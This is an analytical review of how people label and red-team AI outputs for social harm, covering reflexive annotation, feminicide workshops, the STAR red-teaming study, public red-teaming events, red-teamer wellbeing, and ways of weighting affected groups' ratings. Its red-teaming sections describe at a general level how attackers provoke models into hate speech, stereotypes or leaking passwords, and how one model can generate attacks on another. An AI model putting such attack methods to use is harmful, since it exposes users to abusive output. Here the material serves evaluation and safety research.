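The study can't show that reflection improves ratings, because it had no comparison group. The woman who noticed the language requirement might have noticed it on any second reading. The researchers had also asked participants about their identities beforehand and chosen texts with strong hints of discrimination, which made participants likely to mention identity. And people don't always know why they made a judgment. Thirty participants are also too few to measure the risks. If the exercise seriously upset one rater in 20, there would still be a 21% chance that nobody in a group of 30 was affected.

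A stronger study would randomly assign some people to rate a text once, some to reread it and give reasons, and some to answer the questions about identity as well. If the texts included coded insults with a known meaning, the researchers could see whether the questions helped people find them.

Participants took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so each of the two texts cost about £2.40 in pay. At the same rate, a label that takes one minute costs 15p. Arzberger and colleagues suggest using the method only for high-stakes or contested cases.

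### Workshops on news of gender-related violence

Reflexive annotators worked alone, whereas feminist theorists usually describe a standpoint as something people reach together. Gao and colleagues came closer to this shared process by organising workshops on how newspapers report feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, many of them activists, journalists or researchers. They labelled news articles rather than AI outputs, but a developer could use the same method for a chatbot's answers.

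The organisers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices and invited the participants to change it. One group read a Cuban article reporting that a man had inflicted "several machete blows" on a young woman in a poor settlement. A participant had labelled this detail sensationalism. Another pointed out that naming a weapon people associate with poor communities makes everyone in them seem violent. The first participant then recalled that Chilean newspapers had covered killings in rich families in a much more dignified tone, and suggested widening the category of "othering" to include such details. If the participants had each labelled the article alone, a majority vote could have hidden this point, because the draft definition of "othering" didn't include it.

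A single list for everyone proved impractical. The phrase "passionate outburst", an English example of sensational language, became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, an expression long used to excuse men who killed women. The team therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, found it easier to agree than the English speakers, who came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. Gao and colleagues call the result a "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that people negotiate for a particular setting.

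The team acknowledges that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. Bright would worry that some of the questions were settled before the workshops began, since a person who rejected the idea of feminicide was unlikely to accept the invitation. The workshops show that discussion can change and refine categories, but the team did not compare the participants' labels with those of ordinary crowd workers, so it is unclear how much better the resulting labels are.

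The first workshop was unpaid. Participants in the later ones received $60, or $100 if they led a group. Twenty-eight people later labelled articles at home, an average of 15.5 each. They received $40, plus a bonus of $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five. Someone who labelled 15 would have earned roughly $6 to $13 an article. The subject was distressing, so the team set up group chats and weekly calls where people could support one another. The team also had trouble sending payments abroad, and the researchers sometimes had to advance the money themselves. Gao and colleagues estimate that a job a platform could finish in a week might take months this way.

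### Letting people revise the definition of harm

A developer can also ask people to criticise a definition before anyone uses it to label outputs. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) did this for "erasure" in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*. An existing definition of erasure is, roughly, speech that disempowers social groups by treating people as more alike than they are. Examples include denying that a group exists, or asking whether two groups are "basically the same". In six two-hour workshops in New York, 23 people described their own experiences, proposed definitions and sorted examples before seeing the existing definition.

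Workshop participants agreed with most of the existing definition but found some important gaps. One workshop discussed a system that always wrote about heterosexual couples when a user asked for a love story. A participant said that if it still made the same assumption after 100 prompts, "that would be erasure". The existing definition applied only to individual statements. A rater who sees one story at a time can't report this harm, however well she understands it, because each story may be harmless on its own. A developer would have to show raters the stories together to find the pattern.

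Participants also wanted the definition to cover failures to credit a culture for what it created, such as selling the Chinese game of mahjong as an original product. A harder suggestion was that labels like "anti-vaxxer" erase people because others stop listening to them. Nguyen and colleagues noted that the term describes an ideological position, not a marginalised group, and left open the question of where erasure ends. The researchers had chosen to consult participants without giving them full authority over the definition, including which criticisms to accept.

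The workshops were open to any adult with experience of online media or AI, so participants were not selected for belonging to a group that systems erase. Of the 23 participants, 13 were Asian, six white and three Black; 11 used AI professionally, and the group leaned politically liberal. When the researchers showed them the existing definition, they tended to say it looked reasonable, so their approval is weaker evidence than the gaps they found. Nguyen and colleagues did not build a test from the revisions.

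Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft, worked more closely with affected groups in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*. They began by asking what a good picture of disabled people would look like, partly to avoid making people study offensive images. They partnered with three organisations, one for people with vision impairments in Kenya and two for people with dwarfism, in Kenya and the United States. Over three months, a project leader from each organisation spent three days a week consulting members, collecting pictures, with a target of 400, and explaining why each was a good representation. Each leader then rated about 300 AI-generated images.

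One of those images showed a person of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard. The Kenyan leader rated it "bad". She said the person looked like a child in uniform and could easily fall off the stool, because the stools her members use fold and have an extra step. A label recording that the picture contained a stool would have been accurate but would have missed the problem.

The leaders did not know everything about their own communities. The one who worked with people with vision impairments had assumed that they didn't farm, until he visited rural areas and met many who did. At an earlier workshop, members in Nairobi had worried that rural pictures would reinforce stereotypes. Visits to rural members helped guard against what Táíwò calls elite capture. The two dwarfism organisations also chose different terms, with the Kenyan leader preferring "people of short stature" and the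 American one "people with dwarfism".

The project also provides some evidence that tighter instructions can help leaders express what they know. When the researchers asked leaders to mark anything important in a picture, the leaders marked general items such as a wall clock. The researchers then limited them to five marks, for people, animals and objects that mattered to their community, and judged the results more relevant.

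Thieme and colleagues removed clearly offensive images before the rating task, so the ratings provide little evidence about the models' worst failures. The researchers have also not yet shown that the collections improve an image model.

### What the extra time buys

| Method | Participants' time or pay | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label, assuming one minute at £9 an hour | 15p per label | One choice or score |
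| Reflexive annotating (Arzberger and colleagues) | About £2.40 per text | A score, highlighted passages and reasons |
| Participatory workshops (Gao and colleagues) | $60 to $100 per person for a later workshop, then about $6 to $13 per article for someone who labels 15 | Revised categories and labelled articles |
| Review of a definition (Nguyen and colleagues) | 46 hours in total, for $1,725 | Proposed changes to the definition |
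| Work with disability organisations (Thieme and colleagues) | About 39 days per project leader | Up to 400 pictures with reasons, and about 300 ratings, per organisation |

These figures leave out the researchers' time, which could easily cost more than the participants' pay. They may also make the workshops look too expensive, because a developer can reuse a definition but has to pay extra each time it asks raters to explain themselves. If a developer applied the revised definition of erasure to 100,000 outputs, the $1,725 would add less than two cents to each label.

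A developer with a limited budget could therefore use workshops to decide which questions to put on the form, give ordinary raters clear instructions based on the results, and pay raters to explain a label only when it is surprising. This would work only if ordinary raters could apply the workshops' findings. To test this, the developer could give one group of raters the old instructions and another group the new ones, and see which group's labels better predict the harms that users later report.

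## Who attacks and who judges in red teaming

A rater can judge only the outputs she is shown. Developers use red teaming to find bad outputs before the public does, and it splits the work into three jobs. Someone defines what counts as a failure, someone searches for failures by talking to the model, and someone judges whether a failure occurred.

Suppose a company's rules forbid "hateful content about disabled people". Most attackers will try to provoke insults. An attacker who uses a wheelchair might ask for a message welcoming a new disabled colleague, and the model might call the colleague "an inspiration to us all". If no attacker thinks to ask for this, no judge will see the message. If the judge takes it for a compliment, the company will record that the model behaved well. Even a judge who finds it patronising may have to pass it, because patronising someone isn't obviously "hateful".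 A company could therefore recruit disabled attackers and disabled judges and still miss the harm, because its own staff wrote the rule.

### How STAR divided the work

In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues tested whether it matters who attacks and who judges. In January 2024 the team, mostly at Google DeepMind, had 225 people attack one of the company's models in 8,360 conversations, and 286 people judge the results. Many did both, but nobody saw the same conversation twice. All 313 participants lived in the United States, and the conversations were in English.

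The company decided what counted as a failure. The rules came from its content policy, and the researchers reworded them for participants. For each attack, software generated instructions that specified which rule to break, how adversarial to be and what kind of user to imitate, while the attacker chose the topic. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target, such as Black women. The groups came from four racial labels, three gender labels and combinations of the two. About 27 participants reported a mobility impairment, but the instructions never included disabled people as a group to target.

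Instructions strongly affect what attackers look for. Weidinger and colleagues sampled conversations from their own STAR data, Anthropic's 2022 red teaming, and a public contest at DEF CON, a computer security conference, and sorted them by topic into 20 clusters. The three clusters covering racism, gender bias and hatred of demographic groups made up 51% of the STAR conversations, 15% of Anthropic's and 7% of the contest's. Anthropic's attackers, who had open-ended instructions, more often sought help with crimes or sexually explicit stories, and contestants often tried to get passwords and personal data.

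The researchers conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than specific ones. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they chose the best targets. They also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged as bad, and only 6% of those fell into the same three clusters. Users mostly complained about things like poor advice, computer code and refusals. But users can't flag a harm they don't notice, and someone described in an output may never see it.

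### What in-group and out-group judges flagged

Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and wrote down their reasons. Both normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also sent some conversations to people outside it for comparison. In-group raters alone judged 59% of the conversations about particular groups, out-group raters alone 24%, and both kinds 17%.

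The main table in Weidinger and colleagues gives the share of conversations that each kind of rater marked as definitely or probably breaking the rule:

| Rule | In-group raters | Out-group raters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

In-group raters flagged hate speech noticeably more often than out-group raters did, but the difference for stereotypes could easily be due to chance. A standpoint theorist might have expected a clearer difference for stereotypes, since recognising a stereotype seems to take more background than recognising open hatred. Perhaps attackers mostly drew out well-known stereotypes, which outsiders recognise too.

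The combined figures are unreliable. In the October 2024 revision, the text gives the overall out-group rate as 30%, the main table gives 39% and an appendix table gives 38%. If 30% is right, the gap between the groups is 15 points instead of six. The tables also look wrong, because two sets of ratings that each average about 41% can't average 39% together, unless the combined row covers different conversations. The separate figures for hate speech differ by only a point between the two tables, so they are more reliable.

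In their written reasons, in-group raters were more likely to object to conversations that alluded to their group without naming it, and to "positive" stereotypes, as in the message that calls a disabled colleague an inspiration. Out-group raters more often objected when a user said something prejudiced and the model did not challenge it, even if the model did not endorse the remark. They were also more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer as a reason for not objecting to a conversation.

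If these patterns hold, the out-group raters weren't simply more lenient, because they flagged some things that in-group raters tended to accept. But the researchers found the patterns by reading a sample of explanations, so it is unclear how much of the gap these patterns explain.

### Why more flags do not mean more accuracy

Weidinger and colleagues describe the matched ratings as "more sensitive". For hate speech, that is true in the everyday sense, since matched raters flagged nine more conversations in every 100 than outsiders did. But the study couldn't measure sensitivity in the medical sense, the share of real cases a test catches, because it had no standard apart from the raters' own judgments. The extra flags could all be violations that outsiders missed, or all be false alarms.

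It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from what in-group raters know. They read in their instructions that members of a group are best placed to assess harm to it, "due to their lived experience", and that they were best suited to judge the conversations about their own groups. This may lead conscientious raters to look harder for something to object to. Researchers could separate the effect of this message from that of the raters' knowledge by showing the message to a random half of the raters in each group.

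Some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations, since most went to only one kind of rater. Comparing ratings within the 17% that both kinds judged would remove this problem. The average judge gave about 58 ratings, and the p-values come from an ordinary t-test, which doesn't account for each rater's own strictness, so a few severe raters could make the gap look more certain than it is. Only about six participants described themselves as non-binary.

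If the people who wrote the policy judged a sample of cases themselves, the company could test how well raters applied the policy, but not whether the policy had left out a harm.

The researchers' second reason for matching doesn't depend on accuracy. They think that affected communities should have priority in judging offence against them and that these communities' ratings are more legitimate.

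### Arbitration

When two ratings were at least two steps apart on the scale, a third person from the targeted group arbitrated. She read the conversation and both explanations, then gave her own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. The arbitrator could learn from the explanations about something she had overlooked, which a simple tie-breaking vote would not have allowed.

In one case, a chatbot had told a user, "Remember that not all white women are racist." The arbitrator agreed with one rater that it would have been better not to bring up racism by white women in particular. She also agreed with the other that a chatbot shouldn't call anyone racist because of their race or gender. But she decided that this chatbot had only acknowledged what the user said and hadn't called anyone racist. Weidinger and colleagues report that most arbitrators partly agreed with both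 raters.

The explanations also showed that many disagreements had little to do with social position. Raters disagreed about whether a story that depicts violence against slaves "promotes" hatred, and whether to blame the model when an attacker had tricked it. The developer could settle such questions by writing a clearer rule. Until it does, arbitrators in effect decide case by case what the rule means, which gives them a little power over what counts as a failure.

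The procedure misses some disagreements, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are opposite answers but only one step apart, which is too close to trigger arbitration. It also misses anything both raters overlook, since no arbitrator sees a conversation they agree on. When there is an arbitrator, she reads the raters' reasons but can't question the raters, and they never learn what she decided. In the workshops on news of feminicide, participants could change their minds after hearing one another. To see whether reading the reasons helps, a developer could show them to some arbitrators and give others only the conversation.

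### Whether attackers should belong to the targeted group

Weidinger and colleagues also assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to other people. They expected members' attacks to be more realistic because members would know the insults and stereotypes that malicious users rely on. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attacks, and outsiders in 29%. When breaking any rule counted as success, members succeeded in 41% of attacks and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

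So the study gives no good evidence that members are more successful attackers. They might still be more useful attackers, because a success rate counts ten versions of a familiar slur as ten successes, while the developer may learn more from someone who finds a single harm that nobody had listed.

The researchers' choice of targets led to one discovery. The model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of non-white women but not others, a pattern that neither race nor gender explained on its own. A study that told attackers to target women in one session and Black people in another could have missed this, whoever the attackers were.

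### Who writes the list of failures

Developers often collect prompts meant to provoke bad outputs and reuse them on new models, so the people who built a collection keep influencing which failures others find. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate such datasets. They argue that these people construct harm through their choices of prompts, categories and measures, rather than discovering it as something fixed.

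A comparison of four well-known datasets shows how much definitions of harm vary. Anthropic's dataset defines harm by people's preferences between outputs. HarmBench, from 2024, has about 2,400 test cases based on a standard list of harms such as violence, hate and self-harm. AdvBench, from 2023, has 500 entries and treats an output as harmful if it violates the model's safety constraints, which excludes any harm the developer never thought to prohibit.

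Alvarado Garcia and colleagues find that practitioners' ideas of risk tend to leave out the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. The boiler joke depends on all three. A prompt that asks for "a joke about Polish people" would test something different from a colleague's request for a line to read at Ania's leaving party.

A fixed list has advantages, though. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 people involved in red teaming and observed three public events. At the DEF CON contest in 2023, the organisers gave participants 21 categories of harm to look for. One practitioner, whom the researchers call Paras, liked such lists because they make sure someone checks for each known problem. But he noticed that people fall back on the list even when organisers encourage them to look beyond it. Another, called Pravin,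 objected that telling a crowd worker which judgement to follow "erases their own values".

A developer can get some of both benefits by holding an open session before anyone sees the list, then using the list to fill the gaps. People's first attempts would reflect what worries them, and the developer would still check the harms it knows about.

### Inviting the public

Several people whom Singh and colleagues interviewed thought red teaming needed "cultural expertise", meaning what people know from living as members of a particular group. A practitioner called Gavin implied that he lacked it, saying "it is really hard to offend me" and contrasting himself with people who aren't white, middle-class, middle-aged men.

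The public events produced some modest examples of what such knowledge can add. A student from a small town in India asked a model about her town and got only a general answer. At an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, a participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that was flooded to create a reservoir. The model couldn't answer. Both participants knew what to ask about and could recognise a poor answer. In these cases, the developer can also check their judgements against facts about the two places.

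But people invited to attack a model have little control over what happens next. Singh and colleagues point out that these events let the public test finished systems but not shape those still in development. A student called Zuri saw the DEF CON contest as a way to make AI development fairer, but also worried that the companies were "just harvesting data". Paid experts had similar doubts, because companies rarely told them what their work had changed.

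Some contractors who also campaigned on AI safety chose not to tell the company about a problem they had found, because they feared that once they reported it, their confidentiality agreements would stop them from discussing it publicly. The company may therefore miss the criticisms that its outside experts consider most important.

When a company wants to act on a finding, its staff first look for similar failures and then try to measure how common the problem is, because, as Paras explained, "you cannot make a policy on one example". At present, the company usually decides which problems to measure first, which gives it considerable influence.

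He also compared red teaming to a rapid Covid test, where a positive result probably means there is a problem but a negative one proves little. If 20 disabled people spend an afternoon with a chatbot and find nothing wrong, the company has learned only that these people didn't find a failure in the time they had. Announcing that disabled people had found the chatbot safe would be a clear case of what Coyne calls misattribution.

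### Faith leaders test ChatGPT

Companies red teaming for psychological harms have often invited mental health professionals to take part. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, point out that most people worldwide turn to other kinds of community support in a crisis, and that more people are asking chatbots for spiritual guidance. They had 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders test ChatGPT-5 in a workshop, and also ran a computational audit.

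The leaders identified harms to communities as well as to individuals. Suppose a widower tells a chatbot that he can't face his congregation. The chatbot tells him to take all the time he needs and offers to talk every evening. A rater who thinks only about the widower's feelings that night may find the answer kind. An imam or priest who has visited many bereaved people may worry that the widower will lose touch with the neighbours who would have cooked for him and noticed if he became ill.

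This fits standpoint theory's claim that a person's work affects what she notices. But a faith leader has an interest in people relying on a congregation instead of a chatbot. Leaders also aren't typical members of their communities. A young woman thinking of leaving her religion might welcome an answer that her minister considers harmful. Táíwò's warning about elite capture applies to faith leaders as much as to academics. Eleven leaders can show that a list of harms has left something out, but a developer would need to hear from ordinary members, and from some former members, before deciding what the chatbot should say.

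Faith communities can also contribute without attacking a model themselves. According to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*, the consortium's test includes hundreds of ethical questions, some from contributors in faith communities and others from ChatGPT transcripts. The communities can thus influence what the test covers, though someone still has to decide which answers are good.

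### The strain on people who attack

Unlike a content moderator, who reads abuse that other people have written, a red teamer may have to write it herself. Attackers in the STAR study had conversations averaging 16 turns and were warned in their instructions that they might need to say offensive things and could feel uncomfortable. When the target is her own group, an attacker may have to argue for a prejudice that people have used against her, and then read the model agreeing.

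Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that the unmet mental health needs of red teamers are a workplace safety problem. They look for remedies in other jobs with similar demands, including acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation. The comparison with actors seems especially apt, because red teamers also speak as people whose views they may find repellent. Red teamers might borrow, for instance, a routine for stepping out of the role at the end of a session. Such comparisons are a reasonable place to start, but they can't show how often red teamers are harmed or which remedies would help them.

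*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a workshop proposal, included the well-being of red teamers among the workshop's themes. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) examines people who test models for stereotypes about their own groups. It recommends protection both during and after sessions, including peer support and long-term follow-up care, because distress may appear only later. It also advises against simply copying tools from content moderation. For example, turning images grey can make them easier to bear without impairing people's judgement, but too much blurring hides what they need to assess. The study did not compare safeguards, so it does not show which ones a developer should fund first.

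Weidinger and colleagues built rest and opt-out steps into their tasks and paid people for their time, so nobody had a financial reason to rush. Their results also suggest a way to reduce the burden. If members of a group are no better than outsiders at making a model break a known rule, a developer could have outsiders attack and ask members only to judge the results. Members would still have to read abuse but not write it. Those who wanted to attack could volunteer, and would be most useful looking for harms that aren't already listed.

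Software can also take over much of the attacking. Singh and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind experiment in which one language model wrote prompts for another, and a classifier judged whether the replies were offensive. The experiment tested about ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's study with crowd workers, and uncovered an offensive joke that appeared hundreds of times in the model's training data. But Anthropic has found that automated attacks may be less inventive than people's. Automated attacks also still need good judges. Language models can associate words like "Black" and "Muslim" with negative ones, which leads them to flag harmless replies and miss harmful ones.

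Singh and colleagues therefore want people to check the replies the classifier flags. This will catch its false alarms but not the harms it misses. If the classifier learned from raters who thought "an inspiration to us all" was a compliment, it would pass that message in all of a thousand variations. To find these misses, the developer would also have to show disabled raters a random sample of the replies the classifier had passed.

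## Giving affected groups more weight, and what happens when they disagree

Suppose ten people judge a message that calls a disabled colleague "an inspiration to us all". Two of them use wheelchairs, and both flag it as harmful, as does one of the other eight. The message passes under a majority vote because only three of the ten flagged it. A developer who thinks the two wheelchair users have noticed a real harm will want a different rule, and researchers have proposed several.

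### Weighting the votes

A developer can give the in-group a fixed share of the decision, however few of its members are in the pool. If a is the share of in-group raters who flag an output, b is the share of everyone else who do, and w is the in-group's weight, the score is

S = w·a + (1 − w)·b

and the developer flags the output when S is above 0.5. In this example a is 1 and b is 1/8. A majority vote is the same as setting w to 0.2, the in-group's share of the pool, which gives 0.3. If the in-group gets half the weight, the score is 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56, and the developer flags the message.

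Setting S to 0.5 and solving for w gives the break-even weight:

w = (0.5 − b)/(a − b) = 0.375/0.875 ≈ 0.43

At this weight, each wheelchair user counts as much as three other raters. Any higher weight flags the message.

Now suppose one of the two wheelchair users changes her mind and decides the phrase is harmless. With half the weight still on the in-group, the score falls to 0.25 + 0.06 ≈ 0.31 and the message passes. The break-even weight rises to 1, so even ignoring the other eight raters would only produce a tie. Her change moved the score by 0.25, whereas a change by one of the eight would have moved it by 0.06. Her label gets the same extra weight whether it reflects her knowledge or a click on the wrong button.

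Such rules are unreliable with small pools, even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 70% of all wheelchair users and one in eight other people would flag the message. If the developer could ask everyone, the message would score about 0.41 under the half-weight rule and pass. But two wheelchair users chosen at random will both flag it 49% of the time, so the pool of ten gives the opposite answer about half the time. With 15 wheelchair users, and one in eight outsiders still flagging the message, this would happen only about 4% of the time. Before choosing a weight, a developer therefore needs enough in-group raters that the result doesn't depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

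### Letting the designer choose a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) get around the shortage by predicting labels that raters never gave. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of about 17,000. The model predicts how any of these people would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's other ratings and the groups the person belongs to.

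The designer sets the makeup of the jury, for example 12 people with six seats reserved for women. The software draws 100 juries that fit this makeup, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. It reports the median of those averages, so a few unusual juries make little difference. The designer can also vary the jury by topic, for instance by adding Black jurors when a comment is about racism.

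On a scale from 0 to 4, the jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average. A standard model that gives one prediction for everybody was off by 0.90, and a version that used raters' groups but not their individual habits was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement came from modeling individuals, which fits the evidence that group membership poorly predicts any one person's ratings. The standard model was also much less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

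Gordon and colleagues then asked people who moderate online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data would imply, and changed about 14% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic. The changes were concentrated among comments raters had already disagreed on. This shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

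Predicting ratings eases the shortage of raters but doesn't end it. Moderators asked for some combinations of identities that too few people in the data had, so the researchers had to leave out about 4% of the requested jurors. The test data included ratings from 11,262 people, of whom 424 were Hispanic and only 54 were conservative Hispanic men. Ten raters drawn at random from that data would have less than a 5% chance of including at least one of those men. The software can put the same 54 men on thousands of juries, but they are still its only source of ratings from conservative Hispanic men. It fills the gaps with ratings from people who seem similar, and Gordon and colleagues warn that relying too much on those ratings could erase what is distinctive about a small group's views.

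### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

Someone still has to decide which jury suits which comment. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to automate that choice. One language model identifies the groups a text might harm. Another predicts how offensive each rater would find the text, from 0 to 4, using the rater's demographic traits and answers to a short survey about their experiences online. The system then uses the predicted scores of raters who belong to the identified groups.

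The model's estimates of the targeted group's average score were off by 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. It also became better at predicting how much members of the group would disagree with one another, so it doesn't treat them as having a single opinion.

A developer who relied entirely on such a prediction for the message about the disabled colleague would give wheelchair users a weight of 1. Fleisig and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which the system finds texts where the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority and sends them to human moderators. A developer needs much less confidence in the group's judgement to have a message reviewed than to let the group decide its label. A mistake also does less harm, since a false alarm only takes up a moderator's time.

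The system has to recognise the right group first. On 100 texts that the researchers labelled by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. It would probably have difficulty identifying the group in the joke about Ania and the boiler, which never mentions Poland. It could not have picked the right raters for the "inspiration" message, because the traits it used did not include disability.

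### Training for the group the model serves worst

Weighted votes and juries change the label, but a developer can also leave people's choices as they are and change how the model learns from them. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little effect on the result. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds that this systematically under-serves minority groups. It used controlled data and fixed groups, so the size of the effect in commercial systems is unknown.

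Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average with the worst case:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and L_g(θ) is the average loss on the choices made by group g. The loss uses the same preference formula as ordinary training, and is large when the model gives a low probability to the answers that people in the group chose. The aim is to find the parameters that make the largest group loss as small as possible.

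The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After every training example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a number that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. It adjusts the model more strongly for groups with higher weights. A correction for group size keeps groups with little data from falling behind just because their examples come up less often.

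The researchers tested this on survey questions about subjects such as politics and religion, with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to prefer the most popular answer in each country. The new method reduced the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. However, the training data treated an answer with 51% support the same as one with 95%, so the method protected national majorities but ignored minorities within each country.

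Suppose a model has to give all ten raters the same answer, and let q be the probability it gives to "harmful". Both wheelchair users flagged the message, so their average loss is −ln q. For the other eight it is −(1/8) ln q − (7/8) ln(1 − q). Training on the overall average gives q = 0.3, with a loss of 1.20 for the wheelchair users and 0.46 for everyone else. The worst-group rule raises q, which lowers the wheelchair users' loss and increases the others', until both are 0.69 at q = 0.5. Holding the model there requires giving the wheelchair users a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43, which is also the break-even weight from the simple vote.

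If one wheelchair user changes her mind, the best value of q is still 0.5. The in-group is now evenly split, so no prediction can bring its loss below 0.69, and the algorithm gives the in-group all the weight. The rule therefore gives most weight to people whose choices are hard to predict. A group can be hard to predict simply because its members disagree, not necessarily because of how much they know.

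| Rule | Both wheelchair users flag the message | Only one of them flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.30, passes | 0.20, passes |
| Half the weight to wheelchair users | 0.56, flagged | 0.31, passes |
| Wheelchair users' ratings only | 1.00, flagged | 0.50, tied |
| Worst-group training | 0.50, tied | 0.50, tied |

Ramesh and colleagues avoid such ties by including the group in the model's input, so it can learn a different answer for each group. They acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting to adjust the balance between the two.

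### Newer methods for small and overlapping groups

A related method from 2024, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group and then tries to raise the reward of the group with the lowest. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated a MaxMin-RLHF experiment in which most simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data shrank, and they came close to parity only when that share reached about 20%. With few labels, the minority's reward model was inaccurate, so the system was optimizing for a poor estimate of what the group wanted.

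Their remedy is to learn traits that all groups share from the whole dataset, and use each group's own labels only to estimate how much that group values each trait. This improved win rates by up to 20% over the older method. The new approach should work well for a preference like conciseness, which many people hold to some degree. It seems less promising for a coded insult that only the targeted group recognises, because the majority's labels contain little information about it.

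*APPA* (2026) objects that the 2024 methods focus on the worst-served group at each step and discard what the others could contribute. It instead gives every group a weight that adapts during training.

Overlapping groups cause a different problem, since a gay Muslim woman belongs to at least three groups but receives only one answer. A developer could train separately for each combination of groups, but ten groups can produce up to 1,024 (2^10) combinations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe an algorithm that learns one policy for all the groups at once. They measure its success by "distortion", which compares a group's average satisfaction under the best single policy for that group with its average satisfaction under the learned policy. A value of 1 means the group does as well as it would under its own best policy.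 In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

This algorithm needs more data when the smallest group is smaller. To reach the same accuracy, it needs about 25 times as many users in total when that group makes up 2% of users as when it makes up half.

The algorithm also relies on giving different answers to different users. That works for coffee, because the person who chooses it also drinks it, but a manager requests the welcome message and the new colleague has to read it. If managers like calling people an inspiration, a chatbot tailored to managers will keep doing so, even if it serves wheelchair users well when they use it themselves.

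### Who counts as affected, and how much more they should count

All these methods assume that someone has already drawn up a list of groups. In jury learning, the designer chooses the groups. Gordon and colleagues admit that a designer could deliberately leave out a relevant one, and recommend publishing the jury's composition so that outsiders can object. In the system that predicts targeted groups, the list depends on the texts its software learned from, which people in the United States and Canada had labelled. The worst-group methods can use only the categories recorded in the data, so they cannot identify an unrecorded group as the worst served, even if it is.

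How much more weight an affected group should get depends on the reason for giving it more. Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons to listen to the group a text targets. Its members probably have the most relevant experience, and the text would affect them most. These reasons can lead to different weights.

If affected groups get more weight because they know more, a formula can set that weight. In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed how to combine the votes of people who judge independently but differ in accuracy. When both answers are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each vote should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. Suppose wheelchair users judge messages of this kind correctly 80% of the time and other people 61% of the time. The weights are then 1.39 and 0.45, a ratio of about three to one,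 which is just enough to flag the message. If other people are right 70% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the message is not flagged, although wheelchair users are still better judges.

A developer can estimate these percentages only if it has an independent way to check the ratings. Without one, a weight of one half is a guess. The eight other raters are also unlikely to judge independently if they share the same idea of what counts as a compliment.

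If people get extra weight because they are more affected, that weight doesn't depend on their accuracy. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have argued that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Someone who receives patronising messages every week has more at stake than someone who never will. On this view, she should keep her extra weight even if she is no better than her colleagues at predicting which messages will hurt people. But stakes are no easier to measure than accuracy, and people have an incentive to exaggerate them.

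### When two affected groups conflict

Suppose a user in Britain asks a chatbot what Islam teaches about same-sex relationships, and it replies that most Islamic scholars consider them sinful. Ten people rate the answer. Two are gay, and both flag it because a gay teenager might read it as a condemnation. Three are Muslim and don't flag it, because they think it reports the teaching correctly. One of the remaining five flags it.

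Three of the ten raters again flag the answer. If gay raters get half the weight, the score is 0.56 and the developer flags the answer. If Muslim raters get half the weight and the other seven share the rest, the score is 0.5 × 3/7 ≈ 0.21 and the answer passes. If each group gets a third and the last five people share a third, the score is 0.40 and the answer also passes. The ratings are the same in all three cases, so whoever decides which group is affected in effect chooses the label.

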